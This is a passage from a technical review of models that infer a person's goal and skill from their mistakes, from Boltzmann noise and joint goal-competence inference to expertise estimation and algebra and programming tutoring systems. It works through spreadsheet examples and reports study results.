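A person can make several kinds of error in one task. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two more kinds of error to the planning model. At each step, the person has a small chance of making a slip, which is an action that was not in the plan. The person may also work for a while towards a garbled version of the goal, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear". Alanqary and colleagues call this a mistaken goal, but in this report's terms the goal is still "pear".

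How far someone gets before correcting an error can indicate its type. If someone takes one step out of the house and turns back for their keys, an observer might call it a slip. If they get as far as the bus stop first, poor planning is the better explanation.

In the first experiment, 18 people watched 16 routes through the gem maze and judged which gem the agent wanted. The full model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with their average judgements. In one route, the agent uses its only key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem and gets stuck at the second. Observers recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, even though it could no longer succeed. The Boltzmann model lowered the probability of red at that point and raised that of yellow, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key. An assistant that uses the Boltzmann model will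 discount a user's real goal just when the user most needs help.

In the second experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. The full model's inferences correlated with their judgements at 0.86. When the agent stacked "paer", people concluded that it was trying to spell "pear". The Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

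The researchers also removed one kind of error at a time from the model. In the maze, the full model matched people best when the agent planned badly, but models with only action noise did slightly better when the agent made slips. In the block task, removing slips worsened the match most. The plain Boltzmann model matched people well on the block task's planning errors, probably because the agent only had to undo one or two moves. Random noise may therefore be good enough for modeling small errors that people soon correct.

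The experiments favour the full model in two ways. The researchers designed the inefficient examples to contain the kinds of error that the full model includes, and they tuned each model's settings to the same human judgements they used to evaluate it. The full model still outperformed the others under most of the settings they tried.

People could infer the goal without being able to explain the error. When asked afterwards, they recognized that a mistake had occurred in 81% of such cases in the maze and 70% in the block task, but they correctly identified slips only 20% of the time. An assistant might likewise infer the right goal from a wrong diagnosis of the error. That is enough to finish the job, but not to explain to the user what went wrong.

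### Skill that varies with the situation

An accountant may be reliable with formulas but clumsy with the formatting menu, so a single β describes neither skill well. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the fixed β with a function of the situation. The modeled person then chooses nearly optimally in familiar parts of a task and more randomly in unfamiliar ones.

The extra flexibility makes goals harder to identify, because β and value still appear only as a product. If a user makes mistakes in the column headings, the assistant can't tell whether they find headings difficult or don't care about them. Lerner's solution is to observe several people who share a goal but have different strengths. What they all pursue is then probably the goal, and their differences reflect skill. This works when everyone in a study has the same instructions, but an assistant seldom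 knows that its users want the same thing.

There is also very little evidence for this model. Lerner recovered the settings of simulated people in a small gridworld but did not run the planned experiments with human data.

Newer work provides human evidence for a related idea, that people look further ahead in some situations than in others. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to the behaviour of 52 people who guided a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated motorway. The model contains several planners that have the same goal but look different numbers of steps ahead (two, three, five and ten in the pedestrian task). A separate component learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

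On maps and traffic scenarios it had not seen, the model correctly predicted the next action 64.7% of the time for pedestrians and 71.8% for drivers, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard model with unlimited foresight. This supports describing people's behaviour in terms of varying foresight. The result is less informative about whether the model can infer unknown goals, since every participant in a task was playing for the same kind of score.

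### People who cannot produce the better action

In the models so far, the person could have done better with more luck, knowledge or thought, but sometimes a person is unable to take the better action. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, consider someone who uses a joystick to show a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright, but even their best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee.

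The Boltzmann formula compares a chosen action with the alternatives, so the result depends on which alternatives the robot includes. If it includes every movement the arm could make, most of them spill less than the demonstration did. A robot that starts out undecided then concludes, at any β above zero, that the person wants to spill coffee. Lowering β only makes it less confident in the wrong answer. The remedy is to restrict the comparison to the person's choice set, meaning the demonstrations they could have given.

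The same reasoning applies to a spreadsheet user who has no Hide command. If Delete is the only way to get the figures off the page, the user will press it whichever goal they have. The assistant therefore learns nothing about the goal from the keypress, and its belief in "deleted" stays at 0.10.

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that the two ways of misjudging a choice set have different worst cases. A robot that overestimates what people can do may become certain of the wrong goal, while one that underestimates them may learn nothing and keep its prior. They also argue that overestimation makes a robot too confident in general, but this claim, like the similar one about β, requires a roughly uniform prior. The proofs assume that people always pick the best option available to them.

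The robot can't rely on people to reveal their choice set, because people who are trying to teach it avoid their worst options. In an example with β = 5 and only two kinds of demonstration, tilting the cup or turning it over, the robot has at most a 29% chance of seeing the worse one in 50 attempts. The researchers therefore generate alternatives from what the person did. They add small random deviations and work out what would have happened with fewer joystick commands or with commands that changed less often. These alternatives usually spill more coffee than the real demonstration, so the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

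Ten students tested the method on three tasks that the controls made impossible to demonstrate properly. In one, the cup tilted whenever the arm moved across the table. The robot estimated what the students wanted more accurately with this method than with one that allowed every possible movement or one that added only random deviations. However, the difficulty came from the controls and was much the same for everyone, so the study doesn't show how well the method works for people of different ability.

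This generous interpretation may be wrong for skilled users. An expert who tilts the cup slightly on purpose will look like someone who tried to keep it level and nearly succeeded, because most of the generated alternatives tilt it more. The method suits people who have reached the limit of their ability, so the robot needs some evidence that they have before using it.

### Matching the model to the behaviour

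*Supervised Reward Inference* points out that any method must either assume a model of behaviour or learn one from data. A third option is for the assistant to pick a model for each case. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose which mental states matter, such as a goal or a belief, and to estimate the probabilities that link them. The system then adds another mental state, or looks further back in time, if the gain in certainty justifies the extra computation.

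This saves researchers from designing a model by hand for each new problem, and it did well on several benchmarks. But judging competence by certainty is risky, because a model that assumes a skilled user can be more certain than the others and still be wrong. An assistant would do better to choose the model that best predicts what the user does next.

The table lists signs an assistant could look for. None is conclusive. For example, a newcomer who keeps pressing Delete may have a false belief, a habit or no other command. The last column therefore gives a further observation that would support each explanation.

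| What the assistant sees | Model to try | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors with no pattern | Boltzmann noise with a low β | Costly errors are rarer than cheap ones |
| The same wrong action every time | False belief (Reddy and colleagues) | The error stops once the person learns how the control works |
| The same roundabout method every time | Consistent habit (Laidlaw and Dragan) | The person keeps to it even after learning of a better one |
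| Backtracking to fetch something needed earlier | Limited planning (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) | Each stretch of the route makes sense a few steps ahead |
| One stray action that the person quickly undoes | Slip (Alanqary and colleagues) | The person carries on with the same plan |
| A nearly correct result, such as letters in the wrong order | Garbled goal (Alanqary and colleagues) | The person later rearranges it into the intended result |
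| Reliable work in one part of a task and scattered errors in another | β that varies with the situation (Lerner) | The same part causes trouble in tasks with other goals |
| Repeated attempts that fall short at the same point | Restricted choice set (Jonnavittula and Losey) | The person does better with different controls |

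## Estimating goal and competence together

An assistant seldom knows which β to assume for a new user. It can treat the user's competence as a second unknown, alongside the goal, and estimate both from the same actions. This is joint inference, and even one keypress gives some information about both.

### A mixed population of users

Suppose that half the spreadsheet's users are practised (β = 4) and half are newcomers (β = 1), and that nine in ten of each group want the column hidden. The assistant now has four possibilities to weigh instead of two. For each, it multiplies the share of users by the probability that such a user would press Delete:

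Practised, wants it deleted: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.982 = 0.049

Practised, wants it hidden: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.018 = 0.008

Newcomer, wants it deleted: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.731 = 0.037

Newcomer, wants it hidden: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.269 = 0.121

These add up to 0.215. After one Delete, the belief in "hidden" is (0.008 + 0.121) / 0.215 = 0.60, and the belief that the user is a newcomer is (0.037 + 0.121) / 0.215 = 0.73.

Modelling the two groups separately gives the assistant a belief in "deleted" of 0.40. Giving everyone the average β of 2.5 is simpler, but raises that belief to 0.58. Wrong presses become much rarer as β rises, so newcomers make nearly all of them. Among users who want the column hidden, 1.8% of practised users and 26.9% of newcomers press Delete, an average of 14.3%. A model with one average user predicts only 7.6%.

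In the earlier count of 1,000 practised users and 1,000 newcomers, 429 people pressed Delete. An assistant that uses the average β treats every press as intended and misreads the 258 people who wanted the column hidden. One that allows for two groups treats every press as a mistake and misreads the 171 who wanted it deleted. With each person's true β, the assistant would misread only 89, so it is worth finding out which group each person belongs to.

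That takes more than one action. Suppose the user wants the same thing done to two columns. The table gives the assistant's beliefs after different pairs of actions.

| | Before any action | One Delete | One Delete, one Hide | Two Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised, wants them deleted | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Practised, wants them hidden | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Newcomer, wants them deleted | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
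| Newcomer, wants them hidden | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.30 |

The user has pressed Delete once and Hide once, so exactly one press was an error, whichever goal the user has. The pair is therefore no evidence about the goal, and the belief in "hidden" returns to 0.90. But practised users seldom make such an error, so the belief in "newcomer" rises to 0.92. The assistant then gives less weight to the user's next press. Another Delete would raise the belief in "deleted" to only 0.25, compared with 0.40 for a user the assistant had not observed before.

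After two Deletes, by contrast, the belief in "deleted" rises to 0.70 and the belief in "newcomer" falls back to 0.55, because consistent behaviour looks like skill. Someone who wrongly thinks that Delete hides columns will therefore look more and more like a practised user with an unusual goal.

The assistant can't recognise this newcomer because neither of its two user types has false beliefs. Suppose it adds a third type, the one user in ten who has never heard of Hide and presses Delete whatever the goal, and counts 40% of users as ordinary newcomers. After two Deletes, its belief in "deleted" is 0.41, compared with 0.70 when it had two types. After five, the figures are 0.41 and 0.99. Because such a small change to the calculation alters the conclusion so much, the choice of types matters at least as much as the method of estimating them.

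The calculation also ignores the order of the actions. A Delete followed by a Hide may come from someone who saw the figures vanish, looked for another command and now knows how to hide a column. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for modelling human error assume that a person's way of acting stays fixed, and tries to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning. Assuming that the user is still learning is probably often more realistic for newcomers, who may make a given error only once.

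### Joint inference from demonstrations

Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić applied joint inference to robots that learn from people's demonstrations, in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020). They argue that a robot should learn how expert its human partner is as well as what the partner wants. The joint posterior has the same form as the spreadsheet calculation:

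P(goal, β | demonstrations) ∝ P(goal, β) × P(demonstrations | goal, β)

They propose two ways to estimate goal and competence together. The discrete procedure starts from a finite list of goals and levels of expertise and scores every combination, as in the table above. The optimisation procedure searches the whole range of goals and levels for the pair that best explains the demonstrations, so it can find a goal that nobody thought to list. However, a single best pair doesn't show how close the alternatives were, which an assistant needs to know before it erases someone's figures. After two Deletes, for example, the best pair is a practised user who wants the columns deleted, at 0.45, but a newcomer who wants them hidden is still at 0.30.

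The researchers tested the procedures on simulated demonstrators, whose true goals and expertise they knew, and on data from six real users. Their β is a temperature that they divide by, whereas the Boltzmann formula used here multiplies by β, so a low value in their paper means an expert. The three more expert users had temperatures of 0.28 to 0.30, which correspond to a β of about 3.3 to 3.6 in this report's formula. The other three had temperatures of 0.87 to 1.0, or a β of about 1.0 to 1.15. The paper's text gives the less expert group's temperatures as below 0.7, but its table shows that they were above 0.7.

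The large gap between the groups suggests that real people differ enough for a single β to work badly for some of them, but six users are too few to confirm this. A real person's β also can't be checked against a known value, as a simulated person's can. And because the size of β depends on the scale of the values, a β of 3.5 here doesn't mean the same skill as 3.5 in the spreadsheet.

### What behaviour alone cannot settle

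Inferring goal and competence together requires specifying in advance what kinds of people there are. Without such a list, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies, and any goal can explain any behaviour, because one can always define a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the goal is.

Some of the resulting explanations are absurd, even though they fit everything the spreadsheet user has ever done. The user may want nothing and press keys anyway. They may value each keypress for its own sake, in which case every press is a complete success. Or they may hate each keypress and always choose the available action they hate most.

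A preference for simple explanations may even favour the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, and the three absurd ones add only a line or two to a description of it. A sensible explanation also has to specify the person's biases. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number shifts how much people are willing to pay for something, and the shift seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include that difference and many others like it. The paper does not prove that the sensible explanation is more complex, but presents this as a conjecture, and it is a plausible one.

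Inverse reinforcement learning has no unique answer even when the person is an expert, which is why *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it ill-posed. Observing a person who acts optimally in enough different environments can remove most of the ambiguity that matters, but irrationality adds ambiguity that may remain however many environments are observed.

The possible harm is also large. If an assistant knows nothing about the user's goal, then whatever course of action it takes, the loss will be at least half the maximum possible for some goal the user might have.

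People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and how they err. In their example, a poker player, Alice, holds a very strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, who has been playing with great confidence. She might call because she wants to win money and trusts the odds, which favour her, or because she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and reads his confidence as a sign that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Watching her on a night when she knows Bob's cards would probably show which goal she has, but only if one assumes that she wants the same thing on both nights and pursues it sensibly.

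### Where the missing assumptions come from

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested which assumptions are enough to estimate goal and competence together. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This does not rule out someone who reliably works against their own goal, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the person's goal in some of the tasks.

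In one study, researchers simulated people in a gridworld, with twelve combinations of bias and random noise. A neural network learned how each kind of person planned, and the researchers scored the inferred goals by the share of the maximum reward an agent could collect by pursuing them. When the goals for some tasks were known, the score averaged 89.5%. When no goals were known but the network started out imitating an optimal planner, it was 86.4%. With neither known goals nor that starting point, it was 2.6%. Training the network to assume Boltzmann noise gave 79.7%, and training it to assume perfect planning gave 67.0%.

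The drop to 2.6% demonstrates the theorem's result in practice. The successful results are less useful to an assistant than they look. The method with known goals used 7,000 tasks for each kind of person, more than any spreadsheet user will complete. The network's inaccuracy also reduced performance more than learning the biases improved it. An exact calculation that assumed good planning did better than the learned models for every biased demonstrator without random noise, though it scored only about 9% for two of the noisy ones. The assumption that people are close to optimal is also least true of beginners, for whom an assistant most needs it.

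Calibration takes fewer responses if the assistant only has to measure β, for which Ghosal and colleagues needed twenty. The user doesn't have to notice that a task is for calibration, as long as its goal is clear. If someone clicks on a tutorial step that reads "hide column C", the goal is known, and any detour is evidence about competence. In *Incremental Estimation of Users' Expertise Level*, Carreno-Medrano, Dahiya and colleagues (2019) estimated expertise from how far people's actions were from optimal in a task with a known goal. Their estimate changes with each action, so it can follow a user who improves. Both approaches assume that skill carries over from the known task to the unknown one, but a user who hides columns easily may still be a beginner at pivot tables.

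Corrections are also evidence about goals, as *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences* mentions. Suppose that 60% of users who wanted a column hidden press Undo when the figures vanish, while 5% of those who wanted it deleted press Undo because they have changed their minds. After one Delete, the belief in "hidden" was 0.60. An Undo raises it to 0.95, and carrying on without one lowers it to 0.39. Carrying on is weaker evidence when users are less likely to notice the error. If only 20% of those who wanted the column hidden realise that the figures are gone, carrying on lowers the belief only to 0.56. An assistant that assumes users are satisfied whenever they don't correct it will again be most wrong about beginners, who are less likely to notice errors.

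Undoing an action is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. A correction is evidence of a user's goal only if people's corrections tend to bring things closer to what they want. That assumption is weaker than assuming they get things right the first time, and it seems safer.

### Comparing people with one another

If several people do the same task, an observer can use their differences to estimate who is skilled. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, developed a method that learns how to do a task from a mixed group without any information about their skill. It knows only who gave which demonstration. Their model gives each person an expertise level ρ between 0 and 1:

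P(action) = ρ × P(action under the best policy) + (1 − ρ) / number of actions

A person with expertise level ρ = 1 follows the best policy, and a person with ρ = 0 acts at random. The algorithm searches for the policy and the expertise levels that together make all the demonstrations most probable. People whose actions fit the current estimate of the policy get a higher ρ, and their actions then have more influence on that estimate. The level can also depend on the situation, so one person can be good with the keyboard and another with the figures.

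In one game, the agent had to avoid moving obstacles. It learned from ten simulated demonstrators, one who was almost always right and nine who acted almost at random. The method scored 0.91, compared with 0.18 for ordinary imitation, which treats all demonstrators alike. Not all of that gain came from filtering out bad demonstrators, because when all ten were good, the method scored 0.94 and ordinary imitation scored 0.63.

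The results with real people were more modest. Six people at three skill levels controlled a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. When the method learned from the two worst operators alone, the robot succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 39.3% for a strong imitation method. The averages over all the combinations of operators tested were 66.4% and 61.6%. But with all six operators, who offered the most variation in skill to exploit, both methods reached 78.0%.

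Beliaev and colleagues also tested the expertise estimates on about ten million online chess games. They used only king-and-pawn endgames and divided the players into five groups by rating. The estimated levels rose from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest, with every group in the right order. The method had no access to the rules or the results, so this is good evidence that comparison can reveal skill. But the method ranked large groups of players, and the top two groups differed by only 0.0001, so the test is not evidence that an assistant could judge one person's skill after a few moves.

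Another simulation had three demonstrators and a task with three parts. Each demonstrator was an expert in a different part and nearly random in the other two. The method combined their strengths and scored 0.70, while the best demonstrator scored 0.44. When all three were experts throughout, the method scored 0.89 and the demonstrators scored 0.94, so allowing for incompetence slightly lowered the score when there was none.

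Comparing people raises its own identification problem. Suppose people faced with an unwanted column press Delete 80% of the time and Hide 20%. This could mean that Delete is best in 80% of cases and everyone is an expert, or that Delete is always best and everyone has ρ = 0.6, since 0.6 + 0.4 / 2 = 0.8. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the best policy is recoverable if the method already knows which skills each situation requires and the situations share skills in a suitable way. Lowering everyone's estimated expertise to make a wrong policy fit one situation then worsens the fit in others. The more people there are, the harder it is for a wrong policy to fit them all.

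This works only if errors differ from person to person. If nine people act at random, the model can identify a tenth who is competent, because the others' actions share no pattern. But if nine newcomers all think that Delete hides columns, the model would treat their shared mistake as correct and infer that the one person who uses Hide is incompetent.

A later method infers the goal itself. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) gives each person a β and a bias ε, the difference between the reward the person acts on and the true one. Someone can then be wrong consistently (a large ε) as well as erratically (a low β). The method fits its estimate of the true reward to everyone's behaviour together, giving more weight to people with a high β. Beliaev and Pedarsani observe that standard inverse reinforcement learning produces an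 averaged policy when the demonstrators vary in skill, which is the same problem the average β caused in the spreadsheet.

The predicted behaviour depends on the true reward and the bias only through their sum. Adding an amount to the reward and subtracting it from everyone's bias ε leaves every prediction unchanged, so a good fit alone can't show how much of the sum is goal and how much is error. Separating them requires a further assumption, for instance that biases are small or that they cancel out across people. This is a small-scale version of Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

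Both methods also assume that everyone has the same goal. This is reasonable when a laboratory has asked six people to put a nut on a rod. In a spreadsheet, one person in ten really wants the column deleted, and a model that fits one goal to everyone will treat that wish as bias or lack of skill. An assistant could still compare users to learn which errors are common, but it would need other evidence to decide whether a particular user is making one.

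### A separate β for each judgement

Training on human preferences raises the same problem, since the people who compare answers vary in skill and nobody records how reliable each comparison is. The method in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, which lowers β for judgements that look biased, calculates it from D, a language model's estimate of the probability of bias:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

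Here θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for illustration, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. If one answer is better than the other by one unit, then under the model the first annotator prefers it 72% of the time and the second only 51%, so the second annotator's choice is almost no evidence of which answer is better.

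The main test used about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. The starting language model chose the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. This rose to 67.6% after training with the variable β, but fell to 1.8% after training with β fixed at 1. When the simulated annotators preferred the biased answer five times out of six, instead of three times out of four, the model trained with the variable β still chose the unbiased answer 53.5% of the time.

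These gains depended on how accurately the model that judged the annotators recognised their biases. For the 21 biases it recognised more than 85% of the time, the trained model improved on the one with the fixed β by over 80 percentage points. For the four it recognised less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most one point. The researchers had also corrected the judge with 20 labelled examples of each bias, because it got some kinds systematically backwards. So this method, too, learns about human error from cases where somebody already knows the right answer.

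The paper acknowledges that it risks paternalism by letting a language model judge which preferences people don't really hold. In one of its examples, a doctor sees asthma on a patient's chart, attributes the patient's chest pain to it, and overlooks heart failure. The judge would rightly give that choice a low β. But it would give the same low β to a specialist who settles on asthma for a good reason that isn't in the text. Because the annotators were simulated, the tests can't measure how often that would happen.

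## Tutoring systems: reading errors when the task is known

When an algebra tutoring system sets the equation 2x + 3 = 11, the student's task is to find x, so the system can treat x = 7 as an error rather than as evidence of a different goal. In effect, every exercise is a calibration task. The system still has to infer the student's plan and where it went wrong, because students can reach the same wrong answer in several ways, and each needs a different explanation.

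### PROUST

Johnson and Soloway (1983) describe PROUST, a program that looks for bugs in beginners' Pascal programs. In their view, the code alone isn't enough to identify a bug, because a bug is a mismatch between the code and what the programmer intended.

One of Johnson and Soloway's exercises asks for a program that averages the numbers a user types before entering 99999. One student's program reads the first number into a variable called New, then adds 1 to New instead of reading the next number. If the user types 10, the program averages every whole number from 10 to 99,998 and prints 50,004. Johnson and Soloway suggest that the student overgeneralised, reasoning that because adding 1 to a counter gives the next count, adding 1 to New should give the next input. The line would be correct in a program meant to count, and is a bug here only because the exercise asks for the average of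 the user's inputs.

A tutor can't identify a bug just by comparing the program's output with the correct output, because many different bugs can produce the same wrong output. Johnson and Soloway (1984), in *Intention-Based Diagnosis of Programming Errors*, argue that beginners' programs vary too much for anyone to reason backwards from faulty behaviour to the bug. An earlier system, MENO, compared the code with a list of known bugs without considering the surrounding program, and it "failed miserably", according to the 1983 report.

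PROUST instead tries to reconstruct how the student arrived at the program. Its main test was the Rainfall Problem, which asks students for a program that reads daily rainfall amounts, rejecting negative ones, until the user types 99999. The program must then print the number of valid days, the number of rainy days, the average and the maximum. Here is a simplified version of a buggy solution from the report, with the variables renamed. In Pascal, := stores a value and <> means "is not equal to".

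```
WHILE Rain <> 99999 DO
  BEGIN
    IF Rain < 0 THEN
      Writeln('Please enter a real amount')
    ELSE
      BEGIN
        Total := Total + Rain;
        IF Rain = 0 THEN
          ValidDays := ValidDays + 1
        ELSE
          RainyDays := RainyDays + 1
      END;
    Read(Rain)
  END;
Average := Total / ValidDays;
```

For one dry day followed by days with 4 and 8 millimetres of rain, the average should be 4 millimetres. The program adds 1 to ValidDays only on the dry day, so it divides 12 by 1 and prints 12.

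PROUST turns a description of the task into a list of goals, such as "count the valid days". It then looks for ways to break each goal down. The usual way to count valid days is with one counter. A less common way is to count dry and rainy days separately and add the two.

Next it looks up programming plans, which are standard pieces of code for achieving a goal. The plan for a counter sets a variable to zero before the loop and adds 1 inside it. Because the system has to recognise beginners' work, its library also includes plans that no expert would use.

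PROUST then matches the plan against the code. If ValidDays is a direct counter, the program should add to it for every valid day, but the only line that does so is inside the test for a dry day. PROUST has 15 rules for explaining such differences. One covers the case where a programmer repeats the same line in each branch of a test, which may be done without causing an error. That would account for the line's position, but the other branch should then contain a second copy, and it doesn't. Another rule explains the missing copy as a slip, such as an editing error.

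Before accepting this explanation, PROUST tries the other breakdown, in which the student meant ValidDays to count only dry days. The line is then in the right place, but the student has forgotten to add the two counts. The last line also divides by ValidDays as if it were the count of all valid days, so the student would have used one variable for two things. Johnson and Soloway regard this as a sign of "radical deficiencies" in the ability to design programs. PROUST ranks interpretations by the number and severity of the bugs they require, so it chooses the missing copy. It reports to the student that the program counts an input of zero but not a positive one.

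This ranking favors charitable explanations of students' errors, which probably suits most students. But a student who was confused about what ValidDays meant would be told only about a missing line, not about the confusion.

### How often PROUST was right

Johnson and Soloway ran PROUST on 206 students' solutions to the Rainfall Problem, using each student's first valid Pascal version. It produced a complete analysis for 137 of the programs (67%). Those programs contained 444 bugs, an average of more than three each, and PROUST correctly identified 419 of them (94%). It also reported 32 bugs that didn't exist, so about one report in 14 was a false alarm.

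PROUST gave no diagnosis for the other third of the programs because it rated its analysis of them as too poor. The researchers chose this design because they thought no advice was better than bad advice. The 94% therefore applies only to the programs that PROUST could interpret. The researchers expected unusual bugs and unfamiliar plans to remain a problem, so the students who got no help presumably included many of those who had gone most wrong.

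There is little evidence from other assignments. A later patent, *Method and system for interactive computer science testing*, states that Johnson also used PROUST to grade solutions to a second problem, but that the system was convincingly demonstrated on only one. Each new exercise needs its own description and may need new plans and bugs, and students can go wrong in more ways on a harder exercise. In *Diagnosing Errors in Statistical Problem-Solving*, Sebrechts and Schooler applied the same approach to statistics exercises. Their system, GIDE, accounted for about 82% of the lines and over 95% of the goals in 60 students' t-tests (a standard way to compare two averages). These exercises follow a fairly fixed procedure, which must have helped.

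### Inverse planning for algebra

PROUST gives one best explanation without a probability. It also analyses one program at a time, whereas a student's habits show up over many exercises. Bayesian inverse planning addresses both problems. It is usually used to infer a person's goal, but Anna Rafferty and her colleagues applied it to algebra, where the goal is known, to infer the student's skills.

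Rafferty and Griffiths (2015), in *Interpreting Freeform Equation Solving*, describe a student by six numbers, one for each row of this table.

| Skill | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a term | Keeps the sign when the term changes sides | 2x + 3 = 6 becomes 2x = 6 + 3 |
| Dividing by a coefficient | Multiplies instead | 5x = 1 becomes x = 5 |
| Multiplying out brackets | Multiplies only the first term | 4(x + 3) becomes 4x + 3 |
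| Combining terms | Adds unlike terms | 5 + 2x becomes 7x |
| Arithmetic | Calculates wrongly | 7 + 8 becomes 14 |
| Planning (β) | Takes needless steps or gives up | Stops at 2x = 8 |

The first four errors are mal-rules, wrong rules that learners have picked up. Earlier studies had found that students apply them inconsistently, so the model gives each of the first three a probability. For the fourth, the model records only whether the student considers adding unlike terms. Arithmetic has a separate probability because a student who adds badly needs different help from one who doesn't understand brackets.

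The student can move a term, divide, multiply, combine terms, multiply out brackets or stop. Stopping at a solved equation earns a reward, stopping anywhere else incurs a penalty, and each step has a small cost. The Boltzmann formula then gives the probability of each action, with β measuring how efficiently the student plans. The probability of the next line is a sum over all the actions that could have produced it:

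P(next line | current line, skills) = Σ P(action | current line, skills) × P(next line | current line, action, skills)

The first factor depends on planning, and the second on mal-rules and arithmetic. Multiplying these probabilities across all the lines gives the likelihood of the whole solution. Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with a prior that favours low error rates, and the algorithm approximates the posterior by sampling many possible sets of skills.

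Suppose a student writes 2x = 14 directly under 2x + 3 = 11, and then x = 7. The correct answer is 4. The student may have added 3 to 11 instead of subtracting it, or may have subtracted correctly in principle and miscalculated. For illustration, take three kinds of student. One makes the sign error 80% of the time and miscalculates 5% of the time. One makes the sign error 5% of the time and miscalculates 30% of the time. The third does each only 5% of the time. Suppose also that a miscalculation is equally likely to give any of ten wrong numbers, including 14, and that all three are equally likely to try to move the 3. The probability of the line 2x = 14 is then proportional to:

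Sign-error student: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.761

Student weak at arithmetic: 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.064

Reliable student: 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.052

If 10% of students are of the first kind, 20% of the second and 70% of the third, the tutor's probabilities for the three kinds after this line are 0.61, 0.10 and 0.29. Adding up the cases in which the sign was wrong gives a probability of 0.93 that the line contains a sign error. The tutor is much less sure that the error is a habit, because even reliable students sometimes make one. A second equation helps to settle this. The probability that this is a sign-error student rises to 0.96 if the student repeats the error and falls to 0.26 if the student gets the second equation right.

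Showing more work also helps. If the student had first written 2x = 11 + 3, the tutor could rule out miscalculation. A tutor that receives only the answer, x = 7, can detect the error but not its cause.

### How well the model fits

In an earlier paper, *Diagnosing Algebra Understanding via Inverse Planning* (2014), Rafferty and Griffiths first tested the model on simulated students, whose skills they knew. The median difference between the estimate and the true value was under 0.1 for five of the six numbers and under 0.25 for planning, which is on a wider scale. They then recruited people online to solve twenty equations each. The model found an explanation, though not necessarily the right one, for over 98% of the steps. Its estimates of arithmetic skill also correlated with people's scores on a separate arithmetic worksheet, which is better evidence of accuracy. In later experiments,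 reported in *Assessing Mathematics Misunderstandings via Bayesian Inverse Planning* (2020), its assessments also agreed with those of experienced teachers.

The software's design affects what can be inferred about a student. In the 2015 study, 40 adults with some experience of algebra solved equations in one of two interfaces. One rejected any wrong or inefficient step until the person corrected it. The other let people write what they liked and marked the errors afterwards. People found the second much less frustrating (p < .001), and the model's confidence in its diagnosis of most skills was about the same with both.

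The exception was planning, where the model gave people in the strict interface lower scores on average. These people also gave up more often. The researchers had assigned people to the interfaces at random, so the strict interface probably lowered the scores, since a tool that frustrates its users can make them look less competent than they are.

### Does a diagnosis help the student?

*Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback* (Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths, 2016) tested whether people learn more from practice based on a diagnosis of their skills. In the first of three sessions, each person solved 24 equations and the model estimated their skills. In the second, half the people watched a short video and did exercises on their weakest skill, while the others did the same for a skill chosen at random. The skills available for practice did not include planning. In the third session,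 everyone solved another 24 equations.

The 164 people who finished improved from an average of 12.4 correct equations to 16.6, but those with targeted lessons did not improve reliably more than the others. Everyone received a lesson of some kind, so part of the gain may come from practice.

One reason for the result is that many people had little to gain from targeting. With mastery set at a score of 0.85, the model rated 35% of them as having mastered all five skills, so they needed little teaching, and 14% as having mastered none, so any lesson would suit them. Among the remaining 51%, who had mastered some skills but not others, targeted lessons raised the score by 5.3 equations and random lessons by 3.0 (p < .05).

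This subgroup result is plausible, and it still compares randomly assigned groups. But the researchers looked for it after finding no overall effect. When they set mastery at 0.9 instead of 0.85, the gains were 4.2 and 2.7, and the difference was no longer significant (p = .07). They also found that people improved more when their lesson covered a skill they hadn't mastered. This is weaker evidence, because people weren't randomly assigned to these groups, and those who start with a weak skill have more room to improve.

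### Bayesian knowledge tracing

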